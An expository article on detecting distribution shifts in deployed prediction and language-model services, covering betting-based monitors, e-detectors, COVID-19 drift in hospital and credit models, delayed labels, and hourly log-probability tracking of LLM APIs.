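Suppose a hospital uses an AI scribe, a program that drafts clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. In the reference period, doctors deleted a whole section from 20% of the drafts. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that deletions have become more common. Each draft with a deletion multiplies the money by 1.4, and each draft without one multiplies it by 0.9. At the old rate the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If the gambler's money grows large, the old rate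 probably no longer holds.

Statisticians call the gambler's money a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 if nothing has changed. Raising an alarm at 20 therefore keeps the total probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long monitoring lasts.

A conformal test martingale applies the same idea to any numerical score, such as a classifier's confidence. The monitor ranks each new score within a pool of other scores. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so bets on the rank are fair whatever the distribution of the scores. After a shift, high or low ranks become more common, and the money from the bets grows.

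A single gambler may have lost most of the money by the time a change arrives. An e-detector solves this by starting a new gambler with 1 unit at every observation and adding up everyone's money. If they all place the same bet, the total is easy to update:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

The return $r_t$ is the new observation's value minus the average value in the reference data, and $\lambda$ controls the size of the bet. In the scribe example, $r_t$ is 0.8 for a deletion and −0.2 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the factors are 1.4 and 0.9. Suppose the scribe's software changes after the fourth draft.

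| Draft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section deleted? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One gambler | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.52 |
| E-detector | 0.90 | 1.71 | 3.79 | 4.31 | 7.44 | 11.82 | 11.53 | 17.55 |

If nothing changes, the e-detector's total on average equals the number of units added, one per draft. Setting the alarm at 1,000 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 drafts before a false alarm. Setting it at 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 drafts, even though the same threshold limits the single gambler's probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

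If the deletion rate rose to 60%, each gambler's money would typically grow by 17% per draft. A single gambler who started when the rate changed would need about 19 drafts to reach 20. The e-detector would need roughly 30 drafts to reach 1,000.

### Monitors that learn what to look for

The gambler in this example had to decide in advance to bet on deletions. If a scribe instead started confusing drug names, the gambler's money would not grow. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the gambler change the bet as observations arrive. It adopts the framework of Chu, White and Stinchcombe, in which a sample from the stable period stands in for the unknown old distribution, and applies it to the text and images that generative AI systems take in and produce.

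At each step, the monitor estimates when the data may have changed, using only the observations so far. It trains a simple classifier to separate the observations before that date from those after it, then bets that the next observation will look like the later group. The bets stay approximately fair because the monitor chooses each one before the next observation arrives and uses the reference sample only to calculate the return.

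The experiments tested several ways of describing the data to the classifier. One used embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. Another used a language model to propose yes/no questions, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere, and to answer them for each observation. An ensemble averaged these two monitors. For comparison, the experiments also included fixed monitors that measured, for example, how far each observation lay from the centre of the reference sample.

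| Data | Change | Fastest of the adaptive and fixed monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions, then the ensemble |
| Photographs of seabirds | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then language-model questions |
| Photographs of seabirds | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then language-model questions |
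| Edits to an AI scribe's drafts | The vendor updates the model on 25 February 2026 | Ensemble and embeddings |

At the same guaranteed average run length, the adaptive monitors generally detected the shifts faster than the fixed ones. For the reviews, the language-model questions were only slightly slower than a reference monitor that had been given the true direction of the change. One fixed monitor had been given a written description of the planted shift but was still slow on the reviews, so knowing which change to expect is apparently not enough if the operator expresses it badly in numbers. For yellow bills, the same kind of description worked about as well as the adaptive embeddings.

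The scribe data came from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco. Each observation was the set of edits that turned the scribe's draft into the doctor's final note. All the adaptive monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. The questions also helped identify what had changed. Across 46 questions about unneeded content, the average share of notes with a "yes" fell from 79% to 60%. Doctors also reported better-structured drafts with less unnecessary information. The alarm was correct, but the change was an improvement, so automatically reverting to the previous version would have made the scribe worse.

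Zhou and colleagues used 30 reference observations in these experiments. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 reference observations, the average run length met its target in nearly every setting, but not with 10 observations and a target of 10,000. With 30 observations, the times of false alarms had a similar distribution to those of a monitor that knew the true average before any shift.

An average over many simulated reference samples can hide the error from an unlucky one. In the deletion example, the true rate is 20%, but about a quarter of samples of 30 would contain four deletions or fewer. From four deletions, the monitor would estimate the old rate at 13%, and the gamblers' money would grow by an average of 3.3% per draft even if nothing had changed. A monitor whose question keeps changing is probably less affected, because errors for different questions can partly cancel out. An operator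 who monitors a single fixed question should collect far more than 30 reference observations.

The timing of the changes also favored the monitors. In the review and bird streams, the monitor collected data for 30 observations before it began betting, and the change came after 50. In the scribe streams, betting began after 75 observations and the change came after 100. The change therefore always came 20 or 25 observations after betting began. The experiments counted streams without an alarm as if the alarm had come at the end, which shortens the average delay wherever a monitor missed the change.

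Using a language model to answer the questions cost a median of $2.26 per stream of reviews and $13.59 per stream of clinical notes. Zhou and colleagues warn that this model must not change. If its provider replaced it without notice, the monitor could report a change in the notes when only the model's answers had changed.

### Shifts after a long stable period

A deployed model may run normally for months before a shift occurs. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) measured how the length of this stable period affects conformal test martingales and described two separate problems.

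The standard version ranks each new score among all the scores so far, so shifted scores gradually enter the reference pool. Suppose 200 normal scores come first, and every score after the shift is higher than all of them. The first shifted score ranks at the top, but the fiftieth ranks on average at about the 90th percentile, and the two-hundredth at the 75th. A permanent change therefore looks more and more normal, and a slow monitor may never catch it.

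The second version, by Shaer and colleagues, avoids contamination by ranking every new score against a fixed reference sample. The sample only estimates the old distribution, so the method penalizes each bet in proportion to the bet's size to cover possible error in the estimate. Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated scores whose mean rose by one standard deviation, with 1,000 reference observations and a 5% limit on the total probability of a false alarm. The median delay was 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 stable observations.

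The cause is the money lost before the shift. For the single gambler who bets on deletions, the bets are fair on average, but that average includes a few very lucky runs. In a typical run, the money shrinks by 1.7% per draft while nothing changes. After 4,000 stable drafts, the gambler would need about 425 drafts at the new rate to get back to 1 unit. The tested monitor loses much less because it adjusts its bets and keeps them close to zero in stable periods. But its bets still fluctuate, and each one incurs the penalty. Its learning rule is also designed to match the best constant bet over the whole history, including the thousands of observations when it was best not to bet. Shaer and colleagues had already limited the losses by cancelling very small bets and waiting before the first one. These settings work well only if the operator can guess how long the stable period will last.

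Liu and colleagues' repair divides the initial unit of money among gamblers with different starting dates. Each keeps their share in cash until their date arrives, then begins betting with no memory of earlier data. The share for a start at observation $s$ is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(s+1)} - \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(s+2)}$$

The shares add up to 1. The first gambler gets 37% of the money, and the one who starts at observation 4,001 gets about 2.5 millionths. Money that grows by 17% per observation makes up for such a small share in about 81 observations, while the constant bettor would need 425 to recover. After 4,000 observations, more than 8% of the money is still held in cash.

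The repaired monitor's delay grew only with the logarithm of the stable period's length. On simulated data, it was two to four times as fast as the fixed-reference version after the longest stable periods. When the mean shifted by one standard deviation after 4,000 observations, the repaired monitor detected 90% of shifts within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the fixed-reference version. Liu and colleagues also used both versions to monitor an image classifier's uncertainty on photographs from ImageNet-C, which have artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the corruption, the median delay was 51 images for the repaired monitor and 245 for the fixed-reference version.

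The e-detector also starts a new gambler at every observation, but it gives each one new money and therefore guarantees only the average run length. The restarting portfolio never adds money, so it can limit the total probability of a false alarm. Liu and colleagues prove that under this stronger guarantee, any monitor's detection delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the stable period's length. An operator who expects to investigate alarms and resume monitoring can use an e-detector to avoid this growing delay.

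The ninefold increase in delay matters more when observations arrive slowly. For a chatbot that handles 4,000 requests an hour, a delay of 216 requests would last about three minutes. In a clinic that writes 50 notes a day, the delay would rise from half a day to more than four days.

The repaired monitor still applies the penalty for a small reference sample, which limits how small a shift it can detect. With 200 reference observations and the simplest penalty that Liu and colleagues describe, at 95% confidence, no constant bet would grow if the mean of a normal series shifted by less than about 0.34 standard deviations, however long the shift lasted. The lender's step of 0.8 is well above this limit.

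### How many images to compare at once

Many commercial and open-source tools compare a window of recent observations with a reference sample, rather than accumulating evidence over a whole run. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested how window size affects detection. They trained three image classifiers on aerial photographs from one collection, then tested them on photographs of the same kinds of scene from two others. Accuracy fell by 5 to 14 percentage points.

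The experiments used windows of 16, 32 and 64 images and two open-source libraries, Alibi Detect and NannyML. Tests generally detected a change in a larger share of the shifted windows when the windows were larger, but detection rates differed widely between tests. Alibi Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, which compares two cumulative distributions, had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images. NannyML's test based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, detected few of the shifts with small windows. The ranking of the tests also varied between classifiers and image collections, so an operator could not safely choose a test from one published comparison.

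The study also tested methods that judge each image separately. For the smallest classifier and the collection that caused the larger losses, their AUC was between 0.71 and 0.77. If set to catch 95% of the shifted images, these methods would also have flagged 83% to 88% of the normal ones. Pooling scores across images can still produce a useful test. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a shift of about 0.84 standard deviations, close to the lender's shift. The average score of 16 independent images would then move by 3.4 times its standard deviation, and a single test at the 5% level with a very large reference sample would detect the change about 92% of the time.

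A larger window delays the first possible test. Almansour and Tonguz measured computing time but left out the time needed to collect the images, because it depends on the application. A drone that photographs one scene per second would take 64 seconds to fill the largest window, far longer than most of these methods need to process it. They also measured detection rates only on shifted windows, which doesn't show how often the same test would raise an alarm on normal images. A test with a high detection rate may simply be less strict.

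### The size, speed and duration of real shifts

The experimenters chose the size of most of these shifts, and that choice largely determines how quickly a monitor can detect them. If the old rate is known precisely, a simple test needs only about 12 reviews to detect a rise in mentions of atmosphere from 52% to 88% with 80% power. To detect a rise to 57%, it would need almost 800, more than twice the number of reviews that followed the change in Zhou and colleagues' streams. Liu and colleagues likewise used the most severe level of corruption in ImageNet-C. These experiments can rank monitors on large shifts, but the ranking may not hold for small ones, and the experiments don't show which size is more common in deployment.

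The frequency of breaks is also artificial. In the 2026 contest, half of the series contain a break. On such data, 92% of the alarms from a detector with 56% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would be correct. If only one series in 100 had a break, about 10% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. An operator needs to know how often breaks happen before deciding how seriously to take an alarm, and can't learn that from a contest.

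Nearly all the planted changes are also sudden. Liu and colleagues included gradual drifts, but even the slowest reached one standard deviation after 67 observations. The scribe update is the only real change with a known date in these experiments, and it happened in one department of one hospital. Zhou and colleagues drew the notes at random from the 60 days on each side of the update, so their streams don't preserve any gradual change within either period. If doctors took several weeks to adapt to the new drafts, a monitor running in the hospital would have had to detect a slower, less tidy shift than the one in the experiment.

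Breaks in the contests are permanent by definition, and the other streams also keep their new distribution until they end. But a faulty data feed may last only a few hours before somebody repairs it. Even when the shift came immediately, the fixed-reference monitor had a median delay of 24 observations for a rise of one standard deviation. In more than half of cases, a fault of that size lasting 20 observations would be over before the monitor raised an alarm.

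## Deployed prediction models, the 2020 shock and late labels

In the spring of 2020, a shift with a known date and cause affected many prediction models at once. Within a few weeks, hospitals cancelled planned operations, patients stayed away from emergency departments, and millions of people lost their jobs. Several research teams later examined the scores and outcomes from that period, and their records show which series moved and how people noticed. One set of records is detailed enough to work out when a break test would have raised an alarm.

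### Hospitals in the first wave

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when a score reaches a threshold. The University of Michigan paused these alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained of too many alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts in four US health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of their first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

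| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days before the first case | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

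The model calculated the scores while the patients were in hospital, so the data for a test existed at the time. If the hospitals had run Chow's predictive test every week, with the eight weeks before the first case as the reference period, the 95% prediction intervals would have been 9,910 to 10,477 patients, 8.0% to 10.1% of patients with an alert, and 815 to 1,027 alerts a day. The number of patients fell outside its interval in the week of the first case, the share with an alert did so the next week, and the number of alerts did so the week after that.

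A test on the share would therefore have raised an alarm after about two weeks, one or two weeks before Michigan's pause. That estimate is optimistic because totals for 24 hospitals are much smoother than one hospital's figures, and Wong and colleagues found that the share changed less consistently in smaller hospitals. Eight weeks is also a very short reference period for a test repeated every week.

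The alarm also would not have shown that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had sent home many of their healthier patients, so a larger share of those who remained may really have been at risk. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they point out that even correct alerts might have been of little use, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. The nurses were complaining about workload, which the number of alerts measures directly, although that number was the slowest of the three series to change.

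In Southampton, England, the inputs also changed before the model's performance did. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether a patient arriving at the emergency department would be admitted to the hospital, and tested it afterwards on stored records. Its AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the ADIA Lab contests) was 0.856 before the lockdown of 23 March 2020 and 0.826 from then until the end of April. It had not fallen significantly in the first weeks of March, although by then fewer patients were walking in and the average patient was older.

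These labels arrived quickly, since the hospital soon knows whether it has admitted someone, but the weekly AUROC estimates were noisy. The lockdown data contain about 850 visits a week, which gives a single week's AUROC a margin of error of about ±0.027, nearly as large as the whole drop. An operator would have had to combine several weeks of data to be confident that AUROC had fallen.

The choice of performance measure also affected whether deterioration was visible. In Southampton, average precision, which summarises how many of the predicted admissions are correct, rose during the lockdown. This was because a larger share of patients needed admission, so a prediction of "admit" was more often right, and not because the model had improved. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested models that predict death after surgery at a hospital where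 about 1% of operations were followed by death. Precision at a given rate of detected deaths fell drastically, while the AUROC of one type of model hardly moved. Tracking only average precision in Southampton, or only that AUROC in the surgical study, would have shown no deterioration.

Duckworth and colleagues suggest also monitoring how much each input contributes to the model's predictions, using SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. The contribution of breathing rate rose in March 2020, before the significant drop in AUROC. It had also risen in December 2019, possibly because of influenza, so a break test on this series might have raised an alarm every winter.

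Detecting the change would have been useful because developers could adapt their models to it. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* describes a system that forecasts how many patients will need beds. Models trained on data from after the outbreak, and adjusted for how long admissions now took, forecast better than the hospital's usual six-week average.

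### A national risk score

The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of about 5.5 million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020 with what had happened to them by the following March. They classed the 10% of patients with the highest scores as high-risk.

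| Scores calculated in | Average predicted risk | Patients with the outcome | High-risk patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| December 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| December 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% |

Between December 2018 and December 2019, the average score didn't change, but the outcome became a fifth less common. A break test on the average score, which needs no labels, would have found no change in December 2019. The model now overestimated the risk, but this could be detected only from the outcomes, three months later.

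Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in scores through December 2018, and they associate the later drift with the pandemic. But the largest fall came in the group scored in December 2019, whose 90-day follow-up was mostly over before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. Even if all admissions and deaths had stopped in mid-March, the outcome would have been only about a sixth less common in that group. Something else had probably changed, perhaps how patients used hospitals or how the system recorded that use.

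The model also kept ranking patients about as well as before. In each of the three years, the high-risk group contained between 47% and 50% of the patients who went on to have the outcome. The group's precision fell mainly because the outcome had become rarer while the group still held a tenth of all patients. This added an estimated 7,122 false positives between the last two years. Recalibrating the probabilities might have been enough for users who needed accurate risks, while those who only wanted to know whom to call first had little reason to change the model.

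The analysis took place between 2023 and 2024. The health service calculates the scores every week, so a monitor could have compared each week's scores with outcomes about 90 days later.

### Banks and the missing record

There is much less evidence on credit models. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that about 35% of banks in an August 2020 Bank of England survey on machine learning had seen their models' performance suffer. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (Bank of England, 2021) reports a sample of 26 banks, so this was about nine banks. The 26 held around 88% of UK bank assets, which makes the survey more representative than its size suggests.

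The banks reported only whether an effect was small or large. The published results don't include dates, error rates or how each bank noticed the problem, so it is unclear whether a formal test helped any of them notice it. Some of the other banks may also have been affected. A loan approved in March was only five months old in August, so some lenders may not yet have had the labels to see a deterioration.

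Bholat and colleagues think rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which let borrowers postpone payments, were the likely reasons models needed recalibration. Forbearance also affects the labels, because someone on a payment holiday cannot miss a payment. A model's predictions of default may therefore look too pessimistic until the holiday ends. The government also guaranteed certain business loans in full, and lenders granted them without assessing the borrower's creditworthiness. A monitor of average scores or repayments could have detected breaks caused by any of these policies.

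The evidence on models of consumer demand is mostly anecdotal. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* mentions that lockdowns changed customers' behaviour and forced companies to adjust their sales models. Companies have little reason to publish how wrong their forecasts were or how long they took to notice the errors.

### A change in coefficients or a burst of variance

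A bank that re-estimates its model in a crisis assumes that the relation between the economy and its borrowers has changed. The shocks may instead have been enormous but spread through the economy in the usual way. In 2020, economists had to choose between these two assumptions for their own forecasting models.

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, treated the pandemic as a burst of variance. A VAR, or vector autoregression, predicts several economic variables from their own and one another's past values. Lenza and Primiceri added one factor, $s_t$, to the usual equation:

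$$y_t = C + B_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + B_p y_{t-p} + s_t\,\varepsilon_t$$

The coefficients $C$ and $B$ stay the same throughout. The factor $s_t$ multiplies the standard deviation of the shocks and equals 1 until February 2020. Its estimated values, based on monthly US data on employment, spending and prices, were about 17 in March, 70 in April and 20 in May. Unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April, about a hundred times its typical monthly change.

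Treating these three months as ordinary data made the model's estimated response to a shock grow without limit. Leaving them out gave almost the same coefficients as the version with $s_t$, but made the forecasts look far too certain. Lenza and Primiceri wrote in 2020 that leaving the months out "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the abstract of the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote that it "may underestimate" uncertainty.

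Cascaldi-Garcia (2022), in *Pandemic Priors*, objected to the assumption that one factor scales the shocks to every variable. His model lets each variable's intercept shift by a different amount in each month from March to August 2020. The estimated shifts were large for employment and close to zero for some financial variables. Although these six months make up about 1% of his sample, omitting the shifts changed the model's coefficients enough to reverse its short-term unemployment forecast. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, preferred to discard the extreme months. In another version of *Pandemic Priors*, Cascaldi-Garcia reports that the best setting of his method ignores most, but not all, of the information in those months.

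Even if March 2020 was only a burst of variance and no coefficient changed, a break test will raise an alarm, because an error 70 times the usual size crosses every boundary described so far. The operator should then keep the model, widen the margins of error around its predictions and wait. The burst would also weaken later tests. In Lenza and Primiceri's sample of 378 months, three errors of 17, 70 and 20 standard deviations make the estimated noise about four times too large. A later shift of 0.8 standard deviations would then look like one of 0.2, and the operator would need about 16 times as many observations to detect it. The operator should therefore leave such months out of the reference period.

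If the pandemic shifted the intercepts for six months, the series contains real breaks, but they are too close together for some tests. Bai and Perron's method with a minimum segment of 5% would require each segment of Cascaldi-Garcia's sample to last at least 28 months, so it could not isolate the pandemic. Retraining on the pandemic months alone would be a mistake, because the new model would be wrong as soon as the shift ended.

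Only a lasting change in the coefficients justifies replacing the model, and the first few observations can't establish one. After a lasting shift in the mean, most errors have the same sign until somebody corrects the model. In a burst of variance, large positive and negative errors occur in random order. Six consecutive independent errors have the same sign by chance once in 32 times, so six observations with the same sign would be reasonable evidence of a shift. Collecting six observations takes half a year with monthly data but less than a week with daily logs. The share of patients with a sepsis alert rose for four weeks and then stayed near 23%, which looks much more like a shift in level than a burst of variance.

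A change in the slopes is harder to recognise. Lenza and Primiceri left open whether shocks had begun to spread through the economy differently, because they would need a much longer stretch of data to tell.

### What late labels cost

A monitor that tracks errors avoids much of this ambiguity, since it measures whether the predictions are wrong. But it has to wait for labels. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, and the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 labelled cases on average. The information that each case supplies about the change is

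$$D = 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.05} + 0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.95} = 0.02065$$

and Lorden's bound on the delay is $\ln(10{,}000)/D$, or about 446 labelled cases. As with the lender's scores, the formula leaves out a constant. Page's rule, tuned to exactly this change, would need only about 200 cases. A real monitor doesn't know the new error rate in advance, so 446 is a reasonable figure for planning.

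The calendar time depends on how many decisions the model makes and how long each label takes to arrive. The table compares a loan model, whose outcomes take 90 days, with a model whose labels arrive within a day, such as one that sorts customers' emails for staff who correct its mistakes.

| Decisions per day | Days to make 446 decisions | Alarm, labels within a day | Alarm, 90-day outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
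| 5 | 89 | Day 90 | Day 179 |
| 50 | 9 | Day 10 | Day 99 |
| 500 | 1 | Day 2 | Day 91 |

At 50 decisions a day, the email model would make about 25 extra errors by the time of the alarm, and the loan model almost 250. A better test would hardly help the loan model, since with Page's rule the alarm would come on day 94 instead of day 99. Even if the error rate had quadrupled to 20%, the bound would be 66 cases and the alarm would still come after day 90.

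A busy operator could set a stricter limit on false alarms. At 500 decisions a day, one false alarm per 10,000 cases means one every 20 days. Making false alarms ten times rarer would raise the bound to 557 cases, which adds only a few hours.

The labels that arrive early are a biased sample, because a borrower can default in the first month but a successful repayment is certain only after 90 days. If the lender counts defaults immediately and waits for repayments, recent loans will look worse than old ones. It can avoid this by comparing groups of loans at the same age, for example by the share of each group that defaulted within 30 days.

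After an alarm, the model still has to be repaired. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied the bank BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg, where labels typically take 10 days and validating and deploying a new model takes another 28. They built a stand-in for the bank's model, which accepts or refuses transactions, and replayed about 1.1 million transactions spanning 5.6 years. They compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining triggered by drift detectors, of which they tested 15. They measured performance by Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

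The best schedule without delays scored 0.5909, and the best with both delays scored 0.5871. The researchers estimate that a change of 0.01 at this bank affects about 3,000 transactions, so the delays affected roughly 1,100. The delays also changed the best detector from one based on Page's rule to HDDM-W, which tracks a weighted average of recent errors. Simonetto and colleagues calculate that evaluations that ignore delays overstate the benefit of drift detectors at the bank by up to 40%.

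Detectors were still useful if the bank could retrain often. HDDM-W performed better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule with 136. With seven retrainings or fewer, fixed intervals did best. Detectors that ran statistical tests on the inputs were never among the best combinations of accuracy and cost at this bank, which fits the general weakness of monitoring inputs alone.

The same delays had a worse effect on a model that predicts whether electricity prices will rise or fall. No retraining schedule beat keeping the original model for the whole period, presumably because the market had changed again by the time a new model came into use. When Simonetto and colleagues cut the total delay from 38 days to 10, error-based detectors gave the best results for operators willing to retrain at least 12 times. If repairs take longer than a typical shift lasts, an operator may do better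 to switch the model off or fall back on a simple rule than to retrain it.

### Betting on the error rate

Two replies to these problems come from the same family of methods as the betting monitors of the previous section, but they monitor the model's errors instead of its inputs. Timans and colleagues let the operator set a limit $\epsilon$ on the model's risk, such as an error rate of 5%. A gambler then bets that the risk is above the limit:

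$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \big(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - \epsilon)\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the loss on case $i$ (1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction) and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier cases only. As before, raising an alarm when $M_t$ reaches 20 limits the total probability of a false alarm to 5%, however the data might shift.

With a limit of 5%, the best constant bet against a true error rate of 10% is about 1.05. Each error then doubles the gambler's money, and each correct prediction costs about 5% of it. At the new error rate, the money typically grows by 2.1% per case and reaches 20 after about 145 cases. The gambler loses money during a long stable period, as with the earlier betting monitors. After 1,000 cases at exactly the limit, the gambler needs about 800 more to get back to the starting amount. In Timans and colleagues' worst case, the delay grows in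 proportion to how late the shift comes. Their monitor reduces the losses by estimating the error rate from recent cases and betting nothing while the estimate is below the limit.

The betting monitor was tested on natural shifts as well as artificial ones. In one experiment, a model trained on 11 years of satellite photographs classified land use in photographs from the next five years. For each photograph, it gave a set of possible labels that was meant to include the right one. The share of sets that missed the right label dipped in the second year and then rose sharply. An alarm based on the plain average of the losses went off sooner than the betting monitor, but it gave too many false alarms. Among the procedures that controlled false alarms, the betting monitor was the fastest. Results were similar for a ship's gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out.

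In all these experiments the monitor received each label immediately after the prediction. If the labels arrived in the same order but 90 days late, the limit on false alarms would still hold, and every alarm would come 90 days later.

### A few labels and many estimates

Some operators could pay to get labels quickly, for instance by having doctors check a sample of diagnoses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* aims to get more information from such a sample. A second model estimates labels for all cases, and the method uses the few true labels to correct for that model's mistakes.

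At each step the operator has $n$ labelled cases and $N$ unlabelled ones. The estimated error rate is

$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde\ell_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell_i - \eta\,\tilde\ell_i\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the unlabelled cases and $i$ over the labelled ones. The loss $\ell$ is 1 if the deployed model's prediction differs from the true label, and $\tilde\ell$ is 1 if it differs from the helper's guess. The weight $\eta$ sets how far to rely on the helper. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the helper disagrees with the deployed model on 8% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases it disagrees on 7, but the true labels reveal 11 errors. The helper has missed four errors in 100, so the estimate is 8% + 4% = 12%.

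A poor helper doesn't bias the estimate, because its mistakes affect both sums and cancel on average, but it can make the estimate noisier. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, a true error rate of 10% and a helper that disagrees with the model on 10% of cases, the variance of the estimate is 0.090 using labels alone. Adding the helper lowers the variance to 0.046 if it catches 80% of the real errors, but raises it to 0.186 if its disagreements are unrelated to the real errors. The method therefore adjusts $\eta$ as it goes, using only earlier data.

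The prediction-powered monitor raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence that the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. In the experiments, it received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In a test with increasingly noisy photographs, the true average error rate passed this limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labels did so at about step 800. A monitor using no labels never raised an alarm during the experiment.

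The gain was similar for a language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its true average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the helper and 530 without it. Better helpers shortened the delay. With adaptive weights, the alarm came on average at step 509 when the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B guessed the labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did.

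These savings are modest for 15 extra cases per step. One reason is that the confidence bound has to account for corrected estimates below 0 or above 1. The default settings also allowed a false alarm in up to 25% of runs, far more than the 5% in most of the examples so far. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

Averaging over the whole run causes a further delay, which grows with the model's age. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 10%, with a tolerance of two percentage points. The average since the start passes 7% only after another 667 steps, so a monitor that tests this average could not correctly raise an alarm sooner, even if it recorded every error. Timans and colleagues avoid this delay by testing the current risk instead of the average.

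Prediction-powered monitoring also needs some true labels from the current period. A hospital can get these by paying for expert review, but a lender has to wait for the outcome of a loan that has 90 days left to run. If the lender used older loans for the correction, it would measure the helper model's errors from before the shift, and the estimate would be unbiased only if those errors had stayed the same. That is doubtful when the relation between applicants and defaults has changed.

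Dolin and colleagues, who argue for statistically valid monitoring of clinical AI, list scarce labels among the open problems. They discuss using a surrogate outcome that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome. For the loan model with 50 decisions a day, a 30-day surrogate would move the alarm from day 99 to about day 39, provided that the model's error rate on the surrogate rose by as much. Dolin and colleagues warn that surrogates can become less reliable over time. The payment holidays of 2020 could have made missed first payments a less reliable early sign of default, because the missed payments would have disappeared while many borrowers were still unable to pay.

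## Observed changes in language-model services

Hospitals and banks in 2020 could assume that their models had stayed the same while the world changed, but a company that rents a language model can't. If its support chatbot starts refusing more requests, customers may be asking for different things, or the provider may have changed the model without changing its name. The daily refusal rate can look the same in both cases.

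To distinguish changes in the service from changes in its users, a company can send the service a fixed set of test prompts at regular intervals. Because the prompts stay the same, a lasting change in the answers suggests that the service has changed. The test gives no information about the users.

### One letter, every hour

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the prompt "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from ten providers (an endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model). They requested one token in reply, along with the log probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned) of the most likely first tokens.

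These values fluctuate between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request in a batch with other people's. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged the latest 24 responses and compared them with the 24 before:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens observed, and $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two windows. Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 on one day and −0.9, −1.1 and −3.6 on the next. The absolute differences are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so $S$ is 0.5.

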